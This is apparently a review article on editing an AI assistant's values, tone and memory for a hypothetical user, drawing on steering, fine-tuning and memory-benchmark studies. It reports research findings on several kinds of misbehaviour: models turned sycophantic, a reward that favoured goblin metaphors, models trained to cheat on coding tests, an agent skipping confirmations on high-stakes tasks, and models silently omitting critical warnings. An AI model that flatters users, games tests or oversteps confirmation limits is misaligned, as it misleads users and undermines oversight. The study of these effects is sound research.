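Like AlphaEdit, which protects only the facts on its list, this method protects only the values that have a vector in *G*. Its guarantee also applies only to the activations at the steered layer. Later layers transform those activations in complicated ways, so the model's answers can still shift.

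### How much the correction helped

Pan and colleagues tested the correction on climate change questions from StackExchange, using four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for these values overlapped by 0.70 to 0.85, so Dana's 0.7 is at the low end of that range.

Another language model compared steered and unsteered answers to the same question and judged which emphasized a given value more. The net steering effect is the percentage of comparisons in which the steered answer emphasized the target value more, minus the average of that percentage for the other three values. On 200 questions, the correction raised this score from 5.9% to 14.0% in Llama 3.2 3B.

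One question was how to get a landlord to install better insulation. Plain steering towards accuracy produced arguments about cost savings and property values, while steering with the correction produced suggestions to check the attic, photograph the evidence and measure the insulation's R-value.

The breakdown of the score is less flattering. This table compares contrast vectors, made by the averaging method described above, with RepE vectors, which use the main axis of variation among the differences:

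| Vectors | Method | Wins on target value | Wins on other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Plain | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Contrast | Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |
| RepE | Plain | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7% |
| RepE | Corrected | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8% |

If steering left the other values alone, the steered answers would win about half of those comparisons. Plain contrast steering was already close to 50% on average, although one value could have risen while another fell. Most of the correction's gain came from pushing the other values' win rates below 50%. This counts as success under the net steering effect, but it did not preserve those values. The corrected RepE vectors preserved them better, despite their lower score. The 256-token limit may explain part of the drop, because an answer that says more about justice has less room for economics.

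The net effect can be positive even when the edit fails. When Pan and colleagues used corrected contrast vectors to steer a model towards valuing future generations, the steered answer won only 48.8% of comparisons on that value, but the net effect was still 2.7%.

Gains were smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where the correction raised the score for contrast vectors from 1.0% to 3.4%. On the 3B model, a plain instruction to emphasise the value scored 16.9%, not significantly different from corrected steering, and combining the two scored 27.7%. A company that already uses prompts therefore has reason to add steering, but little reason to switch to steering alone. The correction may matter more for long lists of values. With eight or ten values, plain steering raised the others more than the target, while corrected steering still raised the target more.

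### When related values should move

Pan and colleagues treat changes in other values as a fault unless the user asks for them. Abootorabi and colleagues view such changes more favourably, reasoning that a steering vector that captures what a value means should also strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones.

They collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a particular value and one neutral answer, and made steering vectors using seven methods. Some methods average the differences in activations, as Pan and colleagues did. Others train the vector to make the desired answer more likely. On the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, the overlaps between averaged vectors matched Schwartz's circle with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.51. For the trained vectors, the correlations were 0.03 to 0.12, too low to distinguish from zero.

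The researchers then steered the model towards each value and tested it on the other 19. The averaging methods tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. The trained vectors shifted the target value about as well, but their effects on related values were much less predictable. Testing only the target value would not have revealed this difference.

The match was weaker in the instruction-tuned version of the model, the kind that assistants use, where the best correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33.

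These results are compatible with the spillover that Pan and colleagues found. In their contrast vectors, 70.8% of the variation lay along a single shared direction, which made all the values rise together. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors before comparing them with the circle, and made a similar adjustment to the steering results. Their findings therefore describe what remains after any general rise is removed, so a vector could still raise every value a little and those near its target on the circle slightly more.

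When changing one value also shifts another, whether that shift is coherence or a side effect depends on what the user's edit implies. If Dana asks her assistant to give more weight to self-direction, it should favor self-direction over conformity more often when the two conflict. This is propagation, because she asked for it. But if she asks what to wear to a funeral, and no wish of her own is at stake, the assistant should still advise her to follow custom.

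A rise in a neighbouring value is harder to justify. People who care about achievement are more likely than others to care about power, but Dana could want ambitious career advice without wanting to dominate her colleagues, and she is the authority on whether she does. The assistant can use the circle to guess which values to ask her about, much as it should ask whether she still cycles to work.

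Encouragement doesn't appear on the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that steering a behaviour such as politeness might suppress honesty, but they leave this for future work. The best evidence on this comes from fine-tuning.

### Narrow training and broad changes

In 2025, researchers found that training a model on code with security vulnerabilities could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. It also reports that a model's activations on a test question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the spread of misalignment depends partly on connections already in the model, as do the side effects of editing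 a fact.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a regular pattern in how trained behaviors spread to other subjects. They trained models to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, then counted unsafe answers on other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. They also trained models to be sycophantic about legal or medical questions and tested them on finance, security and sports. The five models were Qwen2.5 14B and 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B.

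For each pair of subjects, the rates of the behaviour fell close to a line:

> Φ⁻¹(*p*_new) ≈ *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained)

Here *p*_trained is the rate on the subject used in training, *p*_new is the rate on another subject, and *a* and *b* are constants. Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a percentage to a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This spreads out rates near 0% and 100%, where there is little room for further change.

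Roughly the same line fitted all five models. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the size of a LoRA adapter mostly moved a model along that line. When these changes reduced the spread, they did so mainly by making the model learn less of the behaviour.

Restricting which layers the training could change had a different effect. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope *b* was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. For sycophancy, the points lay close to the line where the two rates are equal, so *a* is about 0 and *b* about 1.

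| Rate on the trained subject | Unsafe advice elsewhere, first layers trained | Unsafe advice elsewhere, last layers trained | Sycophancy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 84% | 36% | 26% | 84% |
| 98% | 60% | 40% | 98% |

Training only the last layers helps limit the spread of a behaviour once the model has learned it well. But it had no comparable effect on sycophancy, which spread to new subjects at about the rate the model had learned it, whichever layers the researchers trained.

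The pattern is useful for prediction, especially for sycophancy. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted a held-out model's results from the other four, the median *R*² (the share of variation explained) was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Once a company had fitted the line relating sycophancy about novels to sycophancy about taxes, it could measure a new model on novels and get a fair estimate for taxes.

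### Training a model to be encouraging

These results look bad for Dana's request, but Mukherjee and colleagues trained a much more extreme behavior than encouragement. In one of their two printed examples, a user believes that the right reply to a cease-and-desist letter is to send the competitor all of his company's confidential information, and the model tells him he is absolutely right. In both examples, the user gives his name and then states a false belief. If the finance and sports questions follow the same format, the model may have learned to agree with anything that comes after "I believe", which would make the spread look broader than it is.

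Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested something closer to what Dana wants. They took real chatbot conversations and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, then tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

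The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests, with an average increase of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when users said they were sad. In one example, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees with him.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', so fine-tuning by itself does not explain the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model. One of those tests was GSM8K, which Huang and colleagues used to check their preference edits, so a company that relied on it could miss this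 problem.

Dana can't edit her assistant's weights today, so the effect of a prompt matters more to her. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports a test of prompting on two of the models. Asking for warmth in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) also increased errors, but by less and less consistently than training did. The increases reached 12 and 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

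All five models date from 2024, and current ones may separate tone from substance better. The training data also covered all kinds of conversation, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a company trained a model to be warm only about fiction. Dana's request is both narrow and mild, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues studied narrow training with an extreme trait and Ibrahim and colleagues studied broad training with a mild one. It is reasonable to expect some loss of candour outside her novel, but neither study shows how much.

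### A quirk that escaped its personality setting

A trait can also spread from one style setting to the rest of a product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened in ChatGPT. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which had a system prompt that called for playful language. During training, OpenAI rewarded answers that suited this personality, and the reward turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, answers with these words scored higher than answers to the same problem that lacked them.

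The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT, so most of the habit stayed with the personality. But during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training data reinforced the habit. The company retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting.

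This account is a company's reconstruction of events, without the controls of an experiment. The quirk was also easy to notice because "goblin" is a distinctive word. If rewards for a supportive personality had made the model slightly less willing to point out mistakes, the change would have been harder to notice because there would have been no single word to count.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem experimentally in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They propose that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prompt, and local personas that depend on the prompt. If so, training under a prompt that brings out something close to the default persona should change the model's behaviour everywhere, while training under a more unusual prompt should have a more local effect.

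To test this, they fine-tuned two small models to show one of four behaviours under one of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, cheating on coding tests and being sycophantic. For each model, they measured narrowness, which is how often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt minus how often under other prompts. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far the activations under each training prompt were from those under the default prompt.

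The further the training prompt was from the default, the narrower the effect tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Goblins learned under "You are a helpful assistant" also appeared under many other prompts, while those learned under some of the stranger prompts mostly appeared only under the same prompt.

The sycophancy test is especially relevant to Dana. In the training examples, the user always proposed a correct solution to a mathematics problem, and the model learned to praise the user before solving it. The researchers then measured how often the model confirmed incorrect solutions. Training a model to praise users who are right may therefore be enough to make it agree with users who are wrong.

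Earlier training can also make it harder to confine a trait to certain prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins under the default prompt, then to be sycophantic under other prompts. Its narrowness on sycophancy was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training. This suggests that a personal model's adapter might no longer confine a trait to the intended prompts after the company retrains the base model.

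Zhao and colleagues also found a way to keep a behaviour local. They added a penalty to the training loss:

> *L* = *L*_task + average over *x* of KL(*f*₀(· | default prompt, *x*) ‖ *f*(· | default prompt, *x*))

*L*_task is the ordinary loss for learning the new behaviour, *f*₀ is the original model and *f* is the one in training. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much their predictions differ on input *x*, so the penalty discourages any change under the default prompt. With the penalty, the share of Qwen3 4B's answers that mentioned goblins fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts and rose from 56.0% to 61.0% under the training prompt.

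A company could try this for Dana by training the encouraging style under a prompt used only for her fiction, while holding the model's default behaviour fixed. This might work even though restricting the layers did not contain sycophancy, because the prompt clearly signals when to use the style. But the main tests of the penalty covered goblins and cheating on code, so its effect on sycophancy is uncertain. The software would also have to recognise when Dana is asking about her novel.

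### Steering that fades during a conversation

An edit also needs to last. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested value steering over ten-turn conversations. They used two pairs of opposing values, self-direction against security and universalism against power. A language model played the user and pushed towards one value in a pair, while the researchers used system prompts or steering vectors to steer the assistant towards the same value or the opposing one. After every turn, a probe, which is a simple classifier, estimated from the assistant's activations which value the assistant favoured.

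Without steering, all three assistants leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, the average score in 39 of 48 cases ended up on the side the model already favoured. It made little difference whether the user or the steering was pushing towards that side. This count slightly understates the effect of steering, because a model that moved a long way towards security but still slightly favoured self-direction would count as a failure.

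The averages also hide declines within conversations. In one condition, a system prompt steered Qwen3 14B towards self-direction while the user argued for security. The model's score was 2.10 on the first turn, then between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn onwards. Scores also fell in Qwen's unsteered conversations, so the drop does not reflect a loss of steering alone. Still, testing only the first answer would have greatly overstated how strongly the model expressed the value in the rest of the conversation.

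Models edited with steering vectors went back to their old priorities less often, but their text could become incoherent. Steering Qwen towards security made its answers loop repetitively and lowered their coherence from about 84 out of 100 to 25 or less. Steering towards self-direction left the text fluent. Adjusting the strength of the vector during the conversation only delayed the collapse, and reminding the model of its instructions when it drifted did not reliably stop the drift. A user would notice the loops immediately but might not notice a fluent assistant slowly going back to its old priorities.

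If the same pattern holds for tone, an assistant already inclined to be supportive would probably keep up an encouraging style that Dana requested, and might overdo it. The effect of a request for blunter feedback would be more likely to fade as the conversation continued. This is only a prediction, because Liscio and colleagues did not test tone and their users were simulated.

### A test for Dana's request

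To check whether the edit changed the substance of the answers and not just their manner, the tester could collect answers before and after the edit, then have a grader list the problems identified in each answer and their stated severity. The grader should not know which answers came from the edited model. If the edit is local, the lists should match even though the answers are worded differently.

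| Dana's message | After the edit |
|---|---|
| A chapter with a serious plot hole | Kinder wording, with the same problem and the same severity |
| The same chapter, with "I think the plot works" | The same verdict as without the comment |
| A strong chapter | Kinder wording, with no extra claims about its quality |
| A tax return with an invalid deduction | The same answer as before |
| "I'm having an awful week", followed by a false belief about a medicine | The same correction as before |
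| A friend's short story | Either style, or a question about which one she wants |

The last row has no single right answer because Dana asked for encouragement on her own chapters, and her friend may prefer blunt notes. The tester should send each message at the start of a conversation and again at the tenth turn, since a style can fade or grow stronger. The tester should also repeat the test with the opposite edit, a request for blunter feedback. If the assistant misses more problems after each edit, the editing method is probably at fault. If it misses more only after the request for encouragement, the encouragement is the likely cause.

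## Correcting the user's record in stored memory

The company can record Dana's move to Austin by changing the text that the assistant reads before it answers, as consumer assistants already do. This leaves the model's weights alone, so it avoids the damage that builds up with weight edits. But the assistant's answers may still be inconsistent, because the corrected line may share a file with a dozen entries that assume the old address.

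### Editors that leave the weights alone

Some model editors already work partly this way. SERAC, from 2022, keeps a list of edits separate from the model. A trained classifier predicts whether a question falls within the scope of any edit. If it does, a second, smaller model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

For each edit, GRACE stores the activation that the edited question produced at one layer and a replacement for that layer's output. The replacement takes effect only when a new question produces a very similar activation. This is probably why GRACE answered every direct question in Huang and colleagues' preference tests but none of the reworded ones.

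The MQuAKE paper proposes MeLLo, a method that stores edited facts as sentences. The model breaks a question into steps, drafts an answer to each step and looks up the closest stored fact. If the fact contradicts the draft, the model corrects the draft. To find Dana's time zone, it would first retrieve the stored fact that she lives in Austin, and then find Austin's time zone.

All three editors need a step that decides whether an edit applies to a question. In a personal model's memory, retrieval does this job.

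### From Dana's message to the assistant's answer

Suppose Dana mentions in conversation that she has moved from Seattle to Austin. *MEME* (2026), a benchmark released in May 2026, tests six memory systems of four kinds, and each kind would treat her message differently:

| Kind of memory | What the system writes | What happens to "Seattle" | What the model reads when she asks a question |
|---|---|---|---|
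| Raw retrieval (BM25, text-embedding-3-small) | The conversation word for word, in dated chunks | It stays | The five chunks closest to the question, in wording (BM25) or in meaning |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | Short sentences, such as "Lives in Austin" | A language model decides whether to update it, delete it or keep it | The 20 most relevant sentences |
| Knowledge graph (Graphiti) | Dated links, such as Dana – lives in – Austin | A language model can mark the link as no longer valid | Ten results from a search by meaning, keywords and links |
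| Plain files (MD-flat, Karpathy Wiki) | Notes that a language model edits itself | The language model can rewrite it or leave it | Whatever the language model picks out of the notes |

Raw retrieval loses nothing, but the old Seattle conversations remain as easy to find as the new one. The other systems tidy the record as they write it, which can lose detail. Graphiti has its language model paraphrase, and it could reproduce a user's exact words only 3% of the time. MD-flat keeps everything in a single file, while Karpathy Wiki writes daily logs and later compiles them into articles by topic.

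### The case for text

Dana can open her record and read "Seattle" in it, which she can't do with a matrix of weights. Each entry can carry a date, so the assistant can distinguish her current address from a former one. The software undoes a memory edit by restoring the old line, which is much simpler than reversing a weight edit. Deleting a line leaves the other lines unchanged, and the record still works when the company replaces its base model.

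Storing a correction as text should also help the model update related facts, since putting the new fact in the prompt beat weight edits on the RippleEdits benchmark. But in that test, the new fact came just before the question and nothing else in the prompt contradicted it. A real memory store contains months of text from when the old fact was true.

### Corrections that stop at one entry

*MEME* measures how well memory systems cope with that problem. Each of its 100 episodes contains about 35,000 tokens of invented conversation, mostly filler, about either a user's personal life or a software project. The user states some facts and how they depend on one another, then changes one of them. The names are fictitious, so the model can't answer from general knowledge. The table gives an example of each task in terms of Dana's life, with the average score of the six systems:

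| Task | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Repeat a motto that Dana dictated, word for word | 62% |
| Aggregation | List three hobbies that she mentioned in separate conversations | 23% |
| Tracking | List every city she has lived in, in order | 35% |
| Deletion | Stop reporting that she does pottery after she asks the assistant to forget it | 17% |
| Cascade | She said that if she moved to Austin, her dentist would be Dr Ruiz. She moves. Who is her dentist? | 3% |
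| Absence | She said that her route to work depends on where she lives. She moves. What is her route? | 2% |

The last two tasks test dependent facts. Suppose that fact *v* depends on fact *p*, and the user changes *p* to *p\**. The right answer is then:

> *v\** = *φ*(*p\**) if the user gave a rule *φ* for the new case, and "uncertain" if she did not

The calculation can repeat along a chain, so a new city might change Dana's gym, which might then change her exercise class. A system gets credit on the cascade, absence and deletion tests only if it also answered correctly before the change. Otherwise, a system that never stored the fact could pass the deletion test.

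These questions are easier than the ones Dana's move would raise, because the user states each dependency outright, for example by adding "if I move, this would change". Dana would probably never tell her assistant that her commute depends on her address. When the researchers removed these cues, the memory systems still scored near zero.

All the scores below come from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, which both maintained the memory (where the system needed a language model for that) and wrote the answers:

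| System | Deletion | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 21% | 3% | 0% |
| Graphiti | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| MD-flat | 25% | 5% | 6% |
| Karpathy Wiki | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| No memory system, all conversations in the prompt | 45% | 3% | 3% |

The last row suggests that the memory systems are only part of the problem, since the model did just as badly on dependent facts when it could read every conversation. The instructions may have lowered scores too, because the prompt for five of the six systems asked for the value only, which discourages both reasoning and answers such as "uncertain". When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read all the conversations, it scored 34% on absence but still only 5% on cascade. The questions can be answered, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% across the six tasks when the prompt contained only the relevant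 facts.

### Where the correction gets lost

Most of the systems had stored the information they needed. In one episode about a software project, the right answer changed from one person's name to another's, and all six systems gave the old name. Graphiti had stored the change, but its search returned only the rule and the old value. Karpathy Wiki had the change in its daily log but answered from an article that didn't include it. BM25 didn't retrieve the conversation containing the change, and MD-flat's language model read the file but missed the new entry. Mem0 and text-embedding-3-small supplied the change to the answering model, which still gave the old name.

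Cascade scores stayed near zero even when the researchers retrieved up to 40 results, optimised the instructions, removed the filler or had Claude Sonnet 4 write the answers. Retrieving more results did raise absence scores for raw retrieval, to a peak of 24%. With 20 or 40 results, finding the text was no longer the main obstacle, since the prompt already contained both the rule and the change in 84% of the remaining absence failures and 45% of the cascade failures.

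Only using a stronger model to maintain the file made a large difference. With Opus 4.7 maintaining MD-flat's notes, cascade rose from 0% to 32% and absence from 8% to 60% on a subset of 20 episodes. When the user stated a dependency, Opus recorded it beside the fact. When the fact changed, Opus looked for entries that depended on it and rewrote them, so a later search found the new answer as an ordinary line of text. Opus didn't help Mem0 or Graphiti in the same way, because both break the user's words into separate facts or links and lose conditions such as "if I move".

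The improvement came with a 23.5-fold increase in cost per episode, from about 6.5 cents to $1.52. Exact recall fell from 95% to 60%, and tracking fell from 70% to 20%. Tracking probably fell because rewriting an entry in place erases its history. An assistant that replaced "Seattle" with "Austin" throughout Dana's file could get her time zone right but lose the record of where she started her novel. The edit would propagate better but preserve less, which is also a problem with weight editing.

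### Deleting a fact

Some deletion failures probably reflect poor recall before the deletion. Karpathy Wiki, for example, scored only 11% on exact recall. But BM25's exact recall was perfect, so its 27% on deletion probably means that it usually kept reporting the fact it was told to forget. Raw retrieval can't delete anything in response to a message. It saves "please forget that I do pottery" as another chunk, and a later search may return the original conversation without the request.

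A better model helps more with deletion than with dependent facts. MD-flat's deletion score rose from 20% to 80% with Opus 4.7, and to 70% with GLM-5.1, which cost only 1.8 times as much as GPT-4.1 mini.

*MEME* tests requests made in conversation. A delete button is more dependable because the software removes the line without relying on a language model to understand the request. It can still leave copies elsewhere and other entries that reveal the fact. If Dana deletes "lives in Seattle" but her record still lists a dentist near the Space Needle and a writing group in the same neighbourhood, the assistant can easily work out the city.

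### News that nobody labels as a correction

People rarely say when an old fact about them stops being true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026), another benchmark, contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory untrue without contradicting it directly. In some, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the connection is indirect, as when a user who cycles to work later says that he broke his leg playing basketball.

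The researchers hid the two remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation and tested each scenario with three probes. For the cyclist, they are roughly:

- **A direct question.** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **A false premise.** Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **An ordinary request.** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

A language model judged whether each answer took the change into account, and it agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. The table averages the direct and indirect scenarios:

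| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, had the best score of any existing system, although CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, reached 68%. Indirect changes were harder for nearly every system. On the direct question, Gemini was right 92% of the time when both remarks concerned the same thing and 69% of the time when the connection was indirect. Most of the memory systems did no better than GPT-4o mini without a memory system.

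LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, shows why retrieval is not enough. Its search returned the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the answer was still wrong in 56% of those cases. For questions with a false premise, the figure was 99%. The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark, because it found the matching old entry in 60.5% of scenarios but marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating. Both versions then stayed in memory, and the old one usually ranked first in searches for the direct question.

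The false-premise scores may understate how well the models did. A statement today that Dana rides every day is newer evidence than an earlier remark about a broken leg, and a bike still needs maintenance while its owner recovers. Leaving out this probe would raise Gemini's average to about 72%. Some of the indirect clues are also weak. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives there, but the user could be on holiday. A good assistant would ask the user in both cases.

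Remembering information over long periods is also difficult. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, the company's account of its own benchmark, reports that even the strongest systems scored in the low 20s out of 100 when they had to do so across three months. Genies tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and spot-checked newer ones including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Preferences that change with the user's life

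The effect of a life event on someone's preferences is much less clear than the effect of a broken leg on their cycling. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes Socratic discussion but comes to prefer direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job but never the new preference.

The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with a six-month history of about 163,000 tokens. The assistant has to choose which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference. In the November 2026 version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models tested, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This is possible because the researchers kept only questions that a panel of five models got wrong without the history,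 and some of those five were also among the 25 tested.

Outdated preferences account for only part of these low scores. The models mostly had trouble matching a reply to a user's preferences at all. Accuracy was just 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The models chose the outdated reply in 29.2% of their errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. This bias was small but appeared in all 25 models.

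Li and colleagues also checked whether people could infer the new preferences. Three annotators read the user's side of the conversation about the life event, learned the old preference and chose among five possible new ones. A majority picked the intended answer for 86.7% of 60 items, and all three did so for 70%. Their task was much easier than the models' because they didn't have to find the conversation in a six-month history.

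A later experiment made the comparison fairer by giving two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | about 49% | about 69% |

Stating the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, while removing the irrelevant text didn't help. This is good evidence that an explicit correction from the user helps more than a hint. Even with the change stated, GPT-6 Astra got about half the questions wrong.

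On questions about changed preferences, Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history but only 42.2% with BM25 retrieval. BM25 found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than random selection would have. This makes sense because a conversation about becoming a chief executive shares few words with a question about whether it is better to be respected or liked.

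Assistants should not infer new preferences more boldly. To set how often preferences change in the benchmark, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people for 13 weeks about preferences that their planned experiences might affect. Only 17.5% of those experiences were followed by a large change in two to five of the six preferences that the person had linked to the experience. So an assistant that rewrote Dana's preferences after every major event would usually be wrong.

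Preferences can also fade without any event marking the change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 long-running patterns of interest in real engagement data and found that 13% diminished over time. Assistants often failed by bringing up an expired interest, such as shipping a car or planning a cruise. Dana may want moving tips in June and have no use for them by September, even though she never asked the assistant to stop giving them.

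### Too many versions of one fact

An explicit correction can also fail if the history contains enough earlier versions. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) changed the value of one item repeatedly and then asked for the latest value. When Qwen2.5 7B answered incorrectly, it gave an old value of the same item in 331 of 333 cases. In a related test on preferences, a simple classifier could still read the current value from the model's activations when the answer was wrong, so the model hadn't lost that value.

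Stronger models can handle many more changes. With 256 earlier values in the record, GPT-4o gave an outdated one on 32 of 36 questions, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. The newest models in the study did poorly only on much more complicated records. In warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though Opus ran out of space on nine others. Both got all 40 right when the researchers gave them the current state directly. Dana's address history is much simpler than those logs, so a current model should handle it.

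Where the old value appears also matters for weaker models. When Guo and colleagues moved a remark about an old preference closer to the question, Qwen gave the old value 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, even though the remark clearly described the preference as past. GPT-4o made no such errors in either position. A dated line such as "lived in Seattle until June" is therefore useful history for a capable model but may cause mistakes in a small one.

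### When an old record is worse than none

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated users whose preferences reversed. The stored profile still gave the old preference, while feedback in the current session pointed to the new one. During the reversal, a system with append-only memory, which adds entries but never retires them, succeeded on 13.8% of tasks, compared with 83.7% for a system with no memory.

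The simulation followed fixed rules and did not use a language model, so it shows how much harm an old entry can do when a system relies on it, not how often a real assistant would rely on one. The researchers' own system, TEPA, retires an entry to an archive after enough newer evidence contradicts it. TEPA reached 87.2% during the reversal, but over the whole test it did no better than a system with no memory.

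Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when append-only memory does more harm than good:

> *ξη* > *b*

Here *ξ* is the probability that retrieval returns the outdated entry, *η* is the probability that the assistant then follows it, and *b* is the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Suppose retrieval returns "Seattle" for 80% of Dana's questions about local services, and the assistant follows it half the time. The old entry then spoils 40% of the answers. If the rest of her record improves only 25% of them, she would get better answers to these questions with memory switched off.

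Retiring an old entry improves answers to questions about that entry. Zhou and colleagues also ran an existing test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, writing the answers. On questions about a single updated fact, accuracy was 58.3% when the store kept every version active and 89.0% when it retired the old ones. On questions that combined several facts, accuracy was 8% with every version active and 4% with TEPA. The samples for these combined questions were small, but TEPA's low score is unsurprising because it compares two entries only when they answer the same question, such as "home city". Dana's new city would therefore never count as evidence against her old commute.

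### Entries that affect unrelated answers

A memory edit can also change too much, because any line that reaches the prompt can influence the whole answer. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested a stored preference for short answers in 100 scenarios where some information was critical to a decision. The preference made some models leave out critical items, usually without telling the user. It strongly affected Gemini and DeepSeek but barely affected Claude Haiku. A user who asks for short answers because she is tired of long introductions probably doesn't expect the model to omit warnings too.

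In *The Memory Trap*, Lampinen (2026) found similar overreach in six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable. After users asked an agent to skip confirmation on minor coding chores, the agent also skipped it on simulated high-stakes tasks. Memories of conversations about emotional support made models more sycophantic about mathematical work, arguments and poems.

Lampinen traced the problem to two mistakes. The model sometimes wrote a note broader than the user's request, and it sometimes applied a note too broadly when answering. Dana can look for the first mistake by reading her record. If she asked for encouragement on her chapters and the note reads "prefers encouraging feedback", she can add "on her fiction". She can't see the second mistake in the record, because even a perfectly worded note may soften the assistant's advice about her tax return.

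## Making dependent memories and answers follow a correction

Once Dana has corrected her city to Austin, the software can update the memories and answers that depend on it at three points: when it stores the correction, when it looks up entries for a question, and after the assistant has drafted an answer. Most memory systems make poor use of all three. *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark of memory over changing data, found that they updated 82.4% of answers when a new record stated the change outright, but only 41.1% when the change had to be inferred from it. Searching the raw records did better on inferred changes, at 63.1%.

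Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, argue that dependent memories go stale because memory systems, like databases, treat each record separately and do not re-evaluate dependent facts when one fact changes. Zep, a graph-based memory system, has the strongest mechanism in their comparison, but it ends only one link at a time. Ending the link between Dana and Seattle would leave the stored memory of her commute unchanged.

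### Revising related entries when the correction arrives

Chao and colleagues, who built the STALE benchmark of unannounced changes, also built CUPMem, a memory system that revises old entries as soon as new information comes in. CUPMem sorts what it stores about a user into 33 slots across ten areas of life. When Dana mentions her move, it works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the new state, "lives in Austin", and puts it in the slot for her current home, which normally holds one value.
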